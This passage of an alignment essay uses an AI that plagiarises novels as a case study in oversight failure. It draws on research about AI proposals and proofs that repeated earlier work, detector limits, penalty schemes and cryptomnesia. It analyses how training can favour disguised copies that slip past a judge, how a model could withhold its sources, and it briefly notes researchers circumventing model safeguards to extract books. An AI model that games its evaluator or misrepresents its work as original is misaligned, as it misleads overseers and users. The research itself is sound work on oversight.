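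Potthast and colleagues report how much of the copied text each program found. The table gives the results for the program that ranked first overall and for a simple baseline.

| Disguise | Top-ranked program | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 100% |
| Random changes to words | 86% | 4% |
| Translation there and back | 89% | 9% |
| Summary | 41% | 4% |

The baseline found all the unchanged text and very little of anything else. The top-ranked program could detect copying despite random changes and a round of translation, but it missed more than half of the summarised text. Another program found 56% of it.

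The 89% for translation and the commercial tools' near-zero scores come from different tasks. A passage translated into another language and back is still in the language of its source and often keeps many of the same words. The commercial tools had to find the English source of a text in another language, such as Turkish, with no indication of where to look.

The results mostly support Saunders's assumption that an overseer that has both texts will notice the plagiarism, at least when the copy follows its source sentence by sentence. If an agent copied only the plot of a novel, a program that looks for shared passages might find nothing. A person who read both books would have a better chance of noticing, but the PAN tests don't measure this.

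The best comparison programs can also be too slow to use on a large library. According to *STEREO*, only six of the methods presented at PAN are fast enough for large-scale use. *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (2018), an earlier study that looked for text copied from Wikipedia, covered a collection orders of magnitude larger than PAN's data sets, so it used a simpler method with results in the lower middle of the PAN range. Its program works through a ranked list of candidates and can stop after 250 in a row with no shared text, in which case it misses any source further down the list.

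PAN ran another plagiarism detection task in 2025, this time with passages paraphrased by language models. Competitors again received each document with its source. The organisers' strongest program, which compared paragraphs by meaning, found 82% of the copied text, while an older program that matched strings of words found 8%, according to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*.

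The organisers then ran the programs on an older PAN data set with different kinds of copying. Two of the competitors' programs, which had found 57% and 38% of the copied text in the new data, found only 3% and 1% in the old. The word-matching program had the best overall score on the old data. The competitors had tuned their programs on examples of the kinds of copying in the new data. An overseer that tuned a detector on copies it had already caught could likewise miss other kinds of copying.

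## Do today's AI systems pass off existing work as new?

AI systems sometimes present existing work as new, and experts have accepted some of it. The best evidence comes from research proposals and mathematical proofs, because readers who suspect copying can compare the result with earlier papers. In a few of these cases, capable judges missed the copying. None of the cases shows that training rewarded a system for copying, so they support only part of the plagiarism example.

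### Research proposals with the terms changed

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in language technology to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents that AI systems had written. They told the experts to assume the documents were plagiarised and search for the sources. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matches one or two earlier papers part by part. A 4 meant that much of the method combined pieces of two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4s and 5s as plagiarism and asked the researchers who wrote the source papers to confirm these cases.

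The original authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if you include cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the original authors. The plagiarized documents didn't acknowledge their sources.

Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a method that Chenglei Si and colleagues published in 2024. The other 14 were examples that researchers had chosen to show what their systems could do. Four came from Si and colleagues, and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. The confirmed copies include seven of Gupta and Pruthi's 36 proposals and five of the 14 examples.

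One of the showcase proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", closely follows a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues on estimating how far to trust a language model's answers. Each part of the proposed method corresponds to a part of theirs, but the terms are different. For example, their "weighted adjacency matrix" has become a "resonance graph". Lin and colleagues agreed that this was plagiarism. The experts who reviewed the proposal for Si and colleagues hadn't noticed.

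This is probably the closest real case to the copied novel. The disguise is much like changing the characters' names, the source was available to anyone, and the reviewers were experts. Si and colleagues also found that language models weren't very good at evaluating research ideas, which suggests the human reviewers were better judges than the system that wrote the proposal.

However, Si and colleagues had asked the reviewers to rate qualities such as novelty and feasibility rather than to look for a source, and Gupta and Pruthi think this is why they missed the copying. Gupta and Pruthi's own experts didn't know the sources in advance either, but they had a reason to search and worked on topics they knew well. Some of the reviewers' failure may therefore come from searching too little rather than from not knowing the source.

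The reviewers in the earlier study also rated the AI system's proposals as more novel, on average, than proposals written by people. An agent trained on those ratings would get credit for originality that some of its work lacked.

The 24% figure could be too high or too low. The experts had limited time, so they may have missed some sources. But they were told to presume plagiarism, so they may also have seen it too readily. In four cases, researchers who wrote a source paper lowered an expert's score by two points or more. Those researchers aren't neutral either, since they may be quick to see their own ideas in other people's work. Gupta and Pruthi didn't give the experts any proposals written by people, so we don't know how many of those would have looked copied under the same scrutiny.

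### AI models as judges of novelty

The method that produced the proposals already includes a plagiarism check. A language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and collects up to 100 papers. It picks the ten most similar, compares each with the proposal, and discards the proposal if any is substantially the same.

This check removes only about 1% of proposals. Suppose the one it removes from a set of 100 is a copy. If the remaining 99 contain copies at the rate found among the 36 new proposals, they include about 19 more, so the check has caught about one copy in 20. In the earlier example, copying stopped being worthwhile only when the overseer caught one copy in three. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and the experts' standard for copying may differ from the model's.

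Gupta and Pruthi also tested AI judges on copies whose sources they knew. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 480 published papers as a disguised research proposal, then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect the plagiarism under three conditions.

| What the judge had | Copies detected by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Copies detected by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
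| The copy and a search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only the copy | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised almost nine copies in ten when it had the source in front of it and almost none when it didn't. The same model judged in both conditions, so the difference comes from the information it had. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that finding the right paper is difficult and that comparing the two texts is comparatively easy. They suggest that GPT-4o did better with only the copy because it had written the copies itself.

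With a search engine, both models passed the one-in-three mark, but the test was easier than real use. Each copy had a single source, and Gupta and Pruthi had found the sources with the same search engine the judges used. All the test documents were copies, so a judge that called everything plagiarised would have scored 100%. The results don't show how often these judges would wrongly flag original work. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may have memorised more papers and may search better.

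Specialised tools did worse. Gupta and Pruthi gave 36 deliberate copies to OpenScholar, an AI search system with a database of 45 million papers, and to Turnitin, a commercial text-matching service. Neither detected any of them. OpenScholar suggested the right source for one of the 12 documents with confirmed plagiarism, and Turnitin found the source for none.

Some tools, including the index of 50.7 million web documents described earlier, also use word matching to trace a model's output to its training data. They would probably miss the "resonance graph" proposal, which reuses a method rather than its wording.

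### What a model can reproduce from memory

An AI system can copy a text without access to a library if its weights contain that text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get whole books out of four commercial systems (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between systems, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems by how much they have memorised.

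Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less of the text. But they got almost all of four books, two of them still in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers mainly chose books that a different model was known to have memorised well, so the results may not apply to a typical novel.

The researchers knew which book they wanted and used its opening words to extract it, so nobody in this experiment passed anything off as new. They also had to get around the safeguards of two of the systems. But the experiment does show that a system can hold a whole novel in its weights, as the painting version of the example assumes.

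The memorised books tend to be famous. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a study of models whose weights anyone can download, found very large amounts of memorised text by writers such as Lewis Carroll, F. Scott Fitzgerald, J.K. Rowling and J.R.R. Tolkien. This fits the earlier point that an agent copying from memory will have few obscure books to copy from.

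A model needs to memorize much less to copy a plot than to copy a text. *CopyBench* (2024) measures plot copying by listing a novel's main events and characters and counting how many appear in a model's story, leaving out characters named in the prompt. For *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the list includes Atticus agreeing to defend Tom Robinson and Jem destroying Mrs. Dubose's camellias. Stories with more matches tended to resemble the novel's plot more closely. The examples come from Llama 2 models released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but the method can find copying that a word-matching tool would miss if you know which novel to compare.

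### Proofs that were already in print

In mathematics, we can judge whether work is good separately from whether it is new, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it first. A program called Lean can check whether a proof translated into its formal language is correct, but not whether somebody published the same proof 30 years ago.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how a group of researchers learned this from experience. They had wondered for years how many networks on n points you need so that, for every group of two or more points, at least one network has an odd number of links within the group. For three points, a single triangle is enough, because it has one link between any two points and three links among all three. GPT-5 proved that you need at least n/2 networks, rounded down. The researchers then found a construction showing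 that this number is enough.

They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same answer online nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to his. They write that this has "the potential to deceive even seasoned researchers" into thinking their findings are new.

The researchers knew the problem well and could follow the proof, but they didn't know about Alon's paper, so they couldn't tell where the proof came from. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh conversation what it knew about the problem, its answer included Alon's paper and the theorem number. They might have found the source at the start if they had asked this then.

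In a better-known episode from October 2025, people, rather than the AI, presented existing work as new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved ones. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil's post was soon gone, and some OpenAI employees apologised for spreading the claim.

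In this case, the AI system pointed to the sources, and a person presented the results as new. Bloom needed no special skill to correct the mistake, because he knew what "open" meant on his own website.

In December 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities ran an AI agent on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). A checking program built into the agent kept 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 solved the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 answered a question he hadn't meant to ask, often because of an ambiguous definition.

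Nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature. In five cases the agent pointed to an existing solution. In the other four it produced a correct solution itself, and the team later found an earlier one. They searched the agent's reasoning logs to check that it hadn't taken these solutions directly from the literature. They couldn't rule out that it had absorbed them during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

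Searching the literature was the longest and hardest part of the project. At one point the team had counted nine new solutions by the agent, but the count fell to four as they searched further and consulted outside experts. Every reduction came from questions about earlier literature, not from mathematical errors.

The corrections all went in the same direction because a failed search can only make work look more original than it is. A judge who treats every unmatched proof as new will therefore predictably overrate the agent's originality. Feng and colleagues account for this by calling their own count an upper bound.

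Testing many problems at once also makes rediscoveries more common among the successes. Suppose 20 of the 700 problems are old ones with forgotten solutions. The agent solves half of these, because they are easy or because it has seen the answers, but only one in 100 of the rest. It would then solve ten old problems and about seven new ones. Old problems would make up about 3% of the list but nearly 60% of the successes. These numbers are invented, but Feng and colleagues also think the problems the agent resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. A 1981 paper answers one of them in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have realised that Erdős had asked the question.

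A formal check doesn't prevent AI systems from passing off existing work as new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that one of the problems, number 397, was a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Google team's agent had already found the same simple counterexample. The proofs alone don't show whether the two systems solved an easy problem independently or learned the answer from the same source.

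### Disputes over OpenAI's results in 2026

The Erdős problems that AI systems solved were mostly minor, so it isn't surprising that some earlier solutions had gone unnoticed. OpenAI's later results concern much more prominent problems, and the disputes over those results are mainly about credit for particular steps.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an early version of its model Astra. One improves the limit on how densely equal balls can fill a high-dimensional space. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected that the proof introduces as new a technique he and a collaborator had published in 2016. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) says that a web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned their paper as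 the first result.

One search with the right query was enough to find the source. But Miller had helped write that paper, and he noticed the resemblance by the second page. Someone else checking the nearly 250 pages would have had to work out which of many steps to look up. Miller admired the main result but complained about the missing credit.

There was a similar dispute over a second result, Astra's proof about a property of mathematical groups. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He blamed the publicity, which had claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".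 OpenAI later changed that wording.

Nobody in these two disputes claimed that the final theorem was already known. The disputes are about how much borrowing is acceptable without credit, so they are more like the painting than the copied novel. It's unclear how much of the fault lies with the model. OpenAI says people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. Miller wasn't sure whether OpenAI had been careless or its system couldn't find the right citations.

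A dispute in September 2026 involved unpublished work. OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about progress that he and Levent Alpöge had made and adopting their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, acknowledged that the method was similar but denied that their work had influenced the result. The available reports don't establish who is right. If Buckmaster is, a search of published papers would not have revealed the source.

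OpenAI's biggest release came on 6 October 2026, with 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives some early figures. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. It supplied a complete Lean proof for 42%, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

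These figures measure correctness. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a manuscript may prove something already known, that a formal check doesn't establish novelty, and that specialists still have to review both. The count in the title is lower because it leaves out the three withdrawn manuscripts.

Early opinions on originality were mixed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had produced the result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The New York Times questioned how far the results depend on mathematicians' own ideas, ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports. An independent advisory group of mathematicians said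 the release was only the start of the process of understanding the work.

Whole results that turn out to be old are probably rarer in this release than among the Erdős problems, because experts have followed many of these questions for decades and would know of a solution. Uncredited steps are harder to rule out. Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature was the hardest part of assessing 13 results, and this release covers almost 30 times as many problems. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so reviewers have little evidence of what the model drew on in the others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the company's promise to improve citations in future releases.

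### Has training rewarded copying?

In the plagiarism example, training on the judge's scores makes the agent copy more often. None of these studies compares a system before and after such training. Gupta and Pruthi tested finished models, as did the researchers who extracted books. Companies don't usually publish enough about how they train their models to show whether rewards contributed to any of the mathematics cases.

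The closest thing to a reward in these studies is the last stage of Si and colleagues' method before the plagiarism check, in which proposals compete in pairs for five rounds and the strongest go forward. A well-disguised copy of a good paper might do well there. But the competition doesn't change the model that wrote the proposals, and Gupta and Pruthi didn't test whether copies were more common among the winners than the losers.

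A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could train a model to write research proposals, rewarding it with novelty scores from a judge that can't search for sources. Experts told to look for plagiarism could then examine samples from before and after training, without knowing which were which. If the example is right, the share of copies should rise during training, and their sources should become harder to find. If only copies of well-known papers increased, that would suggest the judge was poor, since a good judge would recognise them.

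## Does it matter whether the agent knows that it is copying?

A user who asks for an original novel and gets a copy has a worthless novel, whether or not the agent knew it was copying. Courts can also find human authors liable for copying unknowingly. George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" resembled an older hit, the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", and he said he had copied it unwittingly. The judge ruled that this was still copyright infringement "even though subconsciously accomplished", according to QOSHE's *Unconscious Plagiarism*.

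But the agent's knowledge matters a lot to the overseer, because it determines where she can look for the source's title. The agent may have opened the book while writing. It may have the text in its weights and be able to name the book. Or it may have the text in its weights but be unable to tell that it comes from a book.

### When the agent knows the source

An agent that consults a library can leave a record of which books it opened. Christiano suggests checking the external memory mentioned earlier and also attention, the part of some neural networks that sets how strongly each piece of the input affects the output. The reader can make up to 1,000 comparisons, so if the records show that the agent opened 500 books while writing its novel, she can compare the novel with all of them and will always find the source.

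The trail is less useful if the agent opens too many books. With 3,000 on the list, 1,000 random comparisons will find the source only one time in three, which is the break-even rate from the earlier example. If agents that browse more widely get caught less often, training will favour wider browsing, even if the agent doesn't plan it. The reader could respond by starting with the books the agent spent longest on, since an agent usually has to read a whole novel to rewrite it.

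If the agent wrote from memory, there is no list of books for the overseer to check, so the overseer needs the new techniques that Christiano called for. There is at least something for those techniques to find if the agent can identify the book it copied. In that case, informed oversight requires the overseer to learn that the novel is a copy, because the agent knows this.

An agent that knows its text comes from a book may never use that fact while it writes. You can hum a tune without thinking of its name, even though you could give the name if someone asked. Christiano hoped that an overseer could defend against an agent's tricks by watching it think and concentrating on whatever trick it was considering. An overseer watching this agent might see it working out a plot but never thinking of a book. The overseer would also need to find out what the agent could say about the text if asked.

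### When the agent can't identify the source

A network trained to predict the next word does better if it stores passages that recur in its training data. Storing the title helps only if the title appears nearby, and an extract on a web page may not include it. An agent could therefore reproduce a novel closely without being able to tell that it is copying.

Suppose this agent has two ways of writing. If it outlines the plot first, it produces an original novel worth 6 out of 10. If it drafts without an outline, it produces a novel that looks worth 9, but nine times in ten this is a disguised version of a forgotten book in its weights. Those copies are worth 0 and the originals are worth 9, so novels written this way are worth 0.9 on average. The agent and the reader both believe that all the novels are original.

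The reader knows everything the agent knows, so informed oversight has succeeded. All four premises of the argument for a smarter overseer also hold. The agent expects a 9 for drafting without an outline and believes the result is worth 9, so it can't predict any error in the score. But training leaves the user much worse off. The training rule used earlier multiplies each habit's weight by e^(0.1 × reward) in every round, so with rewards of 9 and 6 the odds of skipping the outline grow by a factor of e^0.3, about 1.35. An agent that starts out skipping it once in a hundred attempts does so more than half the time after 16 rounds and more than 99% of the time after 31. The average value of its novels falls from about 6 to about 1.

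Christiano once suggested that a reward might be good enough if it captures our preferences "for all that the agent can tell". The reward from this agent's reader meets that standard. The standard makes sense for an agent that chooses its actions by thinking about their consequences, since such an agent can't aim at a flaw it doesn't know about. But the copying here comes from a habit, and training can strengthen a habit without the agent understanding why it is rewarded. Saunders's scheme for deterring copying, as he states it, has a similar limit, because it guarantees a negative expected reward only for actions the agent *knows* are forbidden.

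### Dai's objection about training

Wei Dai raised the general form of this problem in reply to Christiano's suggestion about watching the agent think. He imagined an agent that isn't looking for ways to attack the overseer, but whose thoughts about an unrelated topic happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. The agent thinks this way because training selected whatever earned a high reward. An overseer watching for hostile plans would find none, because the pressure to exploit the flaw comes from training.

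Dai suggested, though he was unsure of the terms, that this was a problem of outer alignment, which concerns whether the reward matches what people want. Christiano's suggestion would then address only inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system pursues what the reward was meant to encourage. Unrecognised copying fits Dai's description well, because the score is wrong even though the agent has no bad intentions to discover.

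Another researcher in the discussion agreed that the concern was real and proposed inspecting the history of training. If the training run saved successive versions of the agent, a person working with copies of an earlier version could examine the later ones for signs of a developing attack, then restart training from just before it appeared. Dai pointed out that there could be many versions to inspect. The researcher answered that a binary search would be enough, which checks the middle version and then repeats with whichever half contains the change. The overseer would need about five checks to search the 24 rounds in which copying took over in the first example.

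The researcher also expected training to be much "dumber" than the agent, so that the most worrying attacks would come from the agent. Dai replied that a dumb process with far more computing power could eventually find every possible attack. The researcher agreed, but thought this would happen slowly and continuously, so the overseer would have time to notice. Dai wasn't convinced, because a future training method might identify where training was heading and go straight there.

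Copying supports Dai's side on the first point, because the training process can exploit the reader without being clever. In the example, it only gives more weight to habits that score well. Slow change doesn't help the reader much either, because a version that copies 10% of the time looks like one that has started to write some better novels, and a binary search works only if she can tell a good version from a bad one. The researcher acknowledged that how to look for attacks was still a very open question.

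However, the forgotten book was in the training data, so a record of which texts changed the weights most could narrow the search even when the agent can't name the source. The overseer would then have to know something that the agent doesn't, which goes beyond informed oversight in the narrow sense, but Christiano's universality standard already requires it. In practice, the overseer might not use the training data as well as training did, and the word-matching tools described earlier would probably miss a disguised novel.

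*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This follows if corrections remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The agents needn't know that any of their work is wrong, just as the novelist needn't know that it is copying.

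### Unconscious plagiarism in people

Human authors sometimes can't recognise their own sources. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or inadvertent plagiarism. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, defines it as claiming someone else's idea with no recollection of having come across it before. The leading explanation is that people fail at source monitoring, the process by which they work out where a memory came from.

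Alan Brown and Dana Murphy introduced the standard experiment in 1989. Students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category, such as musical instruments. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and then to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that participants claimed other people's ideas in 3% to 9% of cases. In an account quoted by The Marginalian (2014), 75% of participants did so at least once when recalling their own examples, and 70% when producing new ones. These figures are compatible because someone who gives 16 answers, each with an 8% chance of being another person's, has a 74% chance of doing so at least once.

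In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people who took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) points out a weakness in both studies. Participants had to recall as many answers as they had originally given, so they may have filled the gaps with answers they doubted or even knew were someone else's.

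People still plagiarise when they can leave blanks. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had students in groups of four suggest unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. The students then wrote down improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others, and didn't return to the rest. A week later, 27 students tried to recall their own ideas. Each claimed an average of 0.26 ideas that were other people's from the set they hadn't returned to, and about 1.4 from each set they had improved. More than a third of the improved ideas they listed as their own were somebody else's. Picturing an idea had no significant effect.

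In a second experiment, where students suggested improvements to their university and city, the averages were 0.62 and 1.59. Perfect and Stark also describe earlier studies in which improving an idea once tripled plagiarism, and improving it twice increased it to as much as 13 times the usual level. *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, by Stark, Perfect and Newstead, reported the threefold increase and found that the effect persisted even when participants had a financial reason to avoid plagiarising. The researchers' explanation is that improving an idea feels much like inventing one, so people later confuse the two memories.

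Reworking an idea can therefore hide its origin from the person who reworked it, much as rewriting a novel hides its source from the reader. But the agent's task is more like the one in which students had to produce new ideas, and in that task improving an idea didn't make them more likely to repeat it. In the first experiment they most often repeated ideas they had never returned to, 1.23 on average, and in the second there was no significant difference. The ideas were single words and short suggestions that people had heard once or twice. No laboratory experiment has shown someone unconsciously reproducing a whole novel, and we can't learn from these experiments how a neural network keeps track of its sources.

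Research on unconscious plagiarism in people suggests that failing to recognise a source may be a matter of degree. Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003), in *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*, found that people were less confident in their plagiarised answers than in their correct ones, but still highly certain of many plagiarised answers. If an agent had similar doubts, the reader would learn of them through informed oversight.

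Even weak doubts would be useful. Suppose one in five excellent-looking novels is a copy. A reader who knows this rate but can't tell which novels are copies gives every excellent-looking novel 7.2. Now suppose the agent has some internal sign of doubt, visible to the reader, for 60% of the copies and 20% of the originals. She should give 5.1 to a novel with the sign and 8 to one without it, so copies would earn 6.3 on average and originals 7.4. Copying would still earn slightly more than the agent's ordinary work, which is worth 6, but it would now earn less than writing an excellent original.

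### Can a language model name its own source?

The GPT-5 proof about networks is an informal test of this, because GPT-5 Pro later named the paper that GPT-5 hadn't mentioned. So if a model doesn't mention a source while it is working, that is weak evidence that the source is unavailable to it. The case doesn't show that GPT-5 took the proof from its memory of the paper, and GPT-5 Pro is a different version of the model.

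Researchers could base a better test on Brown and Murphy's design, because Brown and Murphy knew who had suggested each idea. They could write a set of unpublished stories, add them to a model's training data, half with titles and half without, and train the model until it reproduced some of them in disguised form. In a new conversation, they could then show the model its own output and ask where it came from. Any titles it gave for the untitled stories would be invented, which would show how often it guesses. If it named the titled stories correctly, the information would be in its weights, and the overseer would need only a reliable way to get it out.

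The researchers could also mix in stories that the model had made up and ask only whether each one was original. If the model flagged the untitled copies more often than the originals, its answers could help the reader. But it might also flag some original work as copied, since people in Hollins and colleagues' experiments credited their own ideas to their partners more often than they claimed their partners' ideas.

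A wrong answer would be harder to interpret. The model might have the information but fail to connect it with the question, or it might withhold the title because it has learned that admitting to a source lowers its reward. To distinguish either case from ignorance, researchers would have to look for the title in the network's internal activity, which would require the techniques that Christiano said were missing.

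## Can the overseer change the rules so that copying does not pay?

In the earlier example, copying earned more reward than honest writing because the reader caught fewer than one copy in three. If she can't catch more, she could punish the copies she does catch very heavily, reward only work whose merit she understands, or make the agent list its sources.

### Large penalties for rare catches

Saunders starts with a method that has a nonzero probability of catching a forbidden action. When the method catches one, the agent gets a negative reward inversely proportional to that probability. Saunders takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments must grow as they become less certain. In the library version of the example, the overseer compares the agent's analysis with a random set of books and punishes the agent if it appears to have plagiarised.

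Suppose a copy that gets past the reader earns 1, and she catches a copy with probability p = 0.001. She would reach that rate with 10,000 random comparisons in the library of 10 million books. If F is the penalty for a caught copy, the expected reward for copying is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × F = 0.999 − 0.001F.

The expected reward for copying is below zero only if the penalty F is greater than 0.999 / 0.001 = 999. For any detection probability p, F must exceed (1 − p)/p times what an undetected copy earns, so halving p roughly doubles the penalty the overseer needs. Saunders wants the expected reward below zero because the agent can always do nothing and earn 0. An agent that understands the rule would then rather submit nothing than a copy. If the agent can submit an honest novel worth 0.6, a penalty of 400 is enough to make copying the worse choice, since copying then earns 0.599 on average.

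To set the penalty, the reader needs to know p, the probability that she catches a copy. With random checking, she can calculate p from the size of the library if the source is in it. If it isn't, p is 0 and no penalty is large enough. With a search tool, p depends on how heavily the agent has rewritten the text. Suppose she sets the penalty at 1,000 because she thinks she catches one copy in 1,000, but the agent finds a disguise that she detects only once in 10,000 times. The expected reward for copying is then 0.9999 − 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 0.9, so the agent again gains by copying.

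*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on how AI systems might come to subvert their developers, describes a similar escalation. The developers of an imagined system called Alex catch and punish some of its misbehaviour, which selects for an Alex that is better at avoiding whatever they could plausibly catch. When p is uncertain, Saunders suggests using a low estimate. The penalty may then be larger than necessary, but it still deters copying that the agent knows about. However, it is hard to choose a low estimate when the agent hasn't yet developed its next way of disguising copied work.

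The reader also has to decide what to draw at random. Saunders's statement of the example suggests drawing a set of library books, with every possible set equally likely. A library of 10 million books has 2^10,000,000 such sets, and most of them contain about half the library, more than she could ever read. If only the exact set of copied books were certain to expose the copying, she would have to assume a probability so low that the penalty would have more than three million digits.

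### Learning from penalties that rarely happen

The main objection in the comments on Saunders's post is that the agent may never learn about the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, in 999 cases out of 1,000 a copy earns 1, and in the other case it loses 1,000. The average is −0.001, but the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is about 1,000. Nearly all of the variance comes from the rare case, since 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000.

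According to the commenter, an agent needs about Var/ε² trials to learn its average reward to within ε. With a variance of 1,000, it would need about 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 trials to learn the average to within 0.1.

| Chance of catching a copy | Penalty | Variance of the reward | Trials needed to learn the average to within 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 101 | 10,000 |
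| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 100 billion |

The agent needs less precision if it only has to learn that copying is worse than honest work worth 0.6. At a catch rate of one in 1,000, estimating the value of copying to within 0.3 would take about 11,000 trials. But in the first example, copying took over after the system had submitted about 1,200 copies, and a reader with that catch rate would have a 30% chance of missing them all. The commenter worried mainly about catch rates below one in a billion. At those rates, the penalty would never appear in training, and the agent would turn out as if the rule didn't exist.

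Saunders replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent doesn't need to experience the penalty, because it can work out that copying loses on average if it correctly models how the overseer calculates the reward. The commenter objected that reinforcement learning agents acquire their goals only through training, so the large punishments have to happen during training. The objection seems right for the novelist in the original example, since the training procedure uses only the text and the score. Saunders's reply would apply to an agent that already aims at reward and knows the rule.

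Saunders also suggests showing the agent staged examples of plagiarism with the appropriate negative rewards. The overseer would know the sources because she would have arranged the copying. She could give every staged copy the average reward directly, which would remove the variance. The commenter objects that the agent may learn only that the staged kind of copying gets punished. For example, it could stop paraphrasing English novels but keep translating Dutch ones. This problem matters most for offences nobody has thought of yet, such as new ways of hiding messages in pictures.

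Saunders also proposed letting the agent ask questions before it acts, such as whether a certain novel would count as plagiarism of a certain book. The agent could then learn what the overseer forbids without having to be caught first. Saunders said he didn't yet have an exact specification, but thought the idea could be tried in a toy model.

Several of these difficulties shrink if the reader can raise p, which she might do by monitoring which books the agent opens or reading parts of its memory. The commenter pointed out that the scheme then becomes mostly the same as informed oversight, and that it is just as doubtful whether the overseer can understand how the agent works. But a one-in-1,000 chance of detecting plagiarism is easier to achieve than a 90% chance, so the penalty could still be useful.

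A penalty for detected copying could be particularly useful alongside a search tool. In the earlier payoff example, the search found one in five heavily rewritten copies, and an undetected copy earned 0.9 against 0.6 for honest work. At that detection rate, any penalty above 0.6 gives honest work a higher expected reward than copying, because 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.6. A penalty just above 0.6 adds little variance, so the agent could learn from it quickly. The overseer would have to raise it if further rewriting made the copies harder to find.

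### The cost to honest agents

Large penalties are dangerous for an honest agent, because the reader may mistake an original novel for a copy. Suppose she does this with probability f, and the penalty is 1,000. An honest novel worth 0.6 then earns 0.6 × (1 − f) − 1,000f on average, which is above zero only if f is below about 0.0006. She makes 10,000 comparisons per novel, so she must make fewer than about one false accusation per 17 million comparisons. Otherwise, the honest agent does better by submitting nothing.

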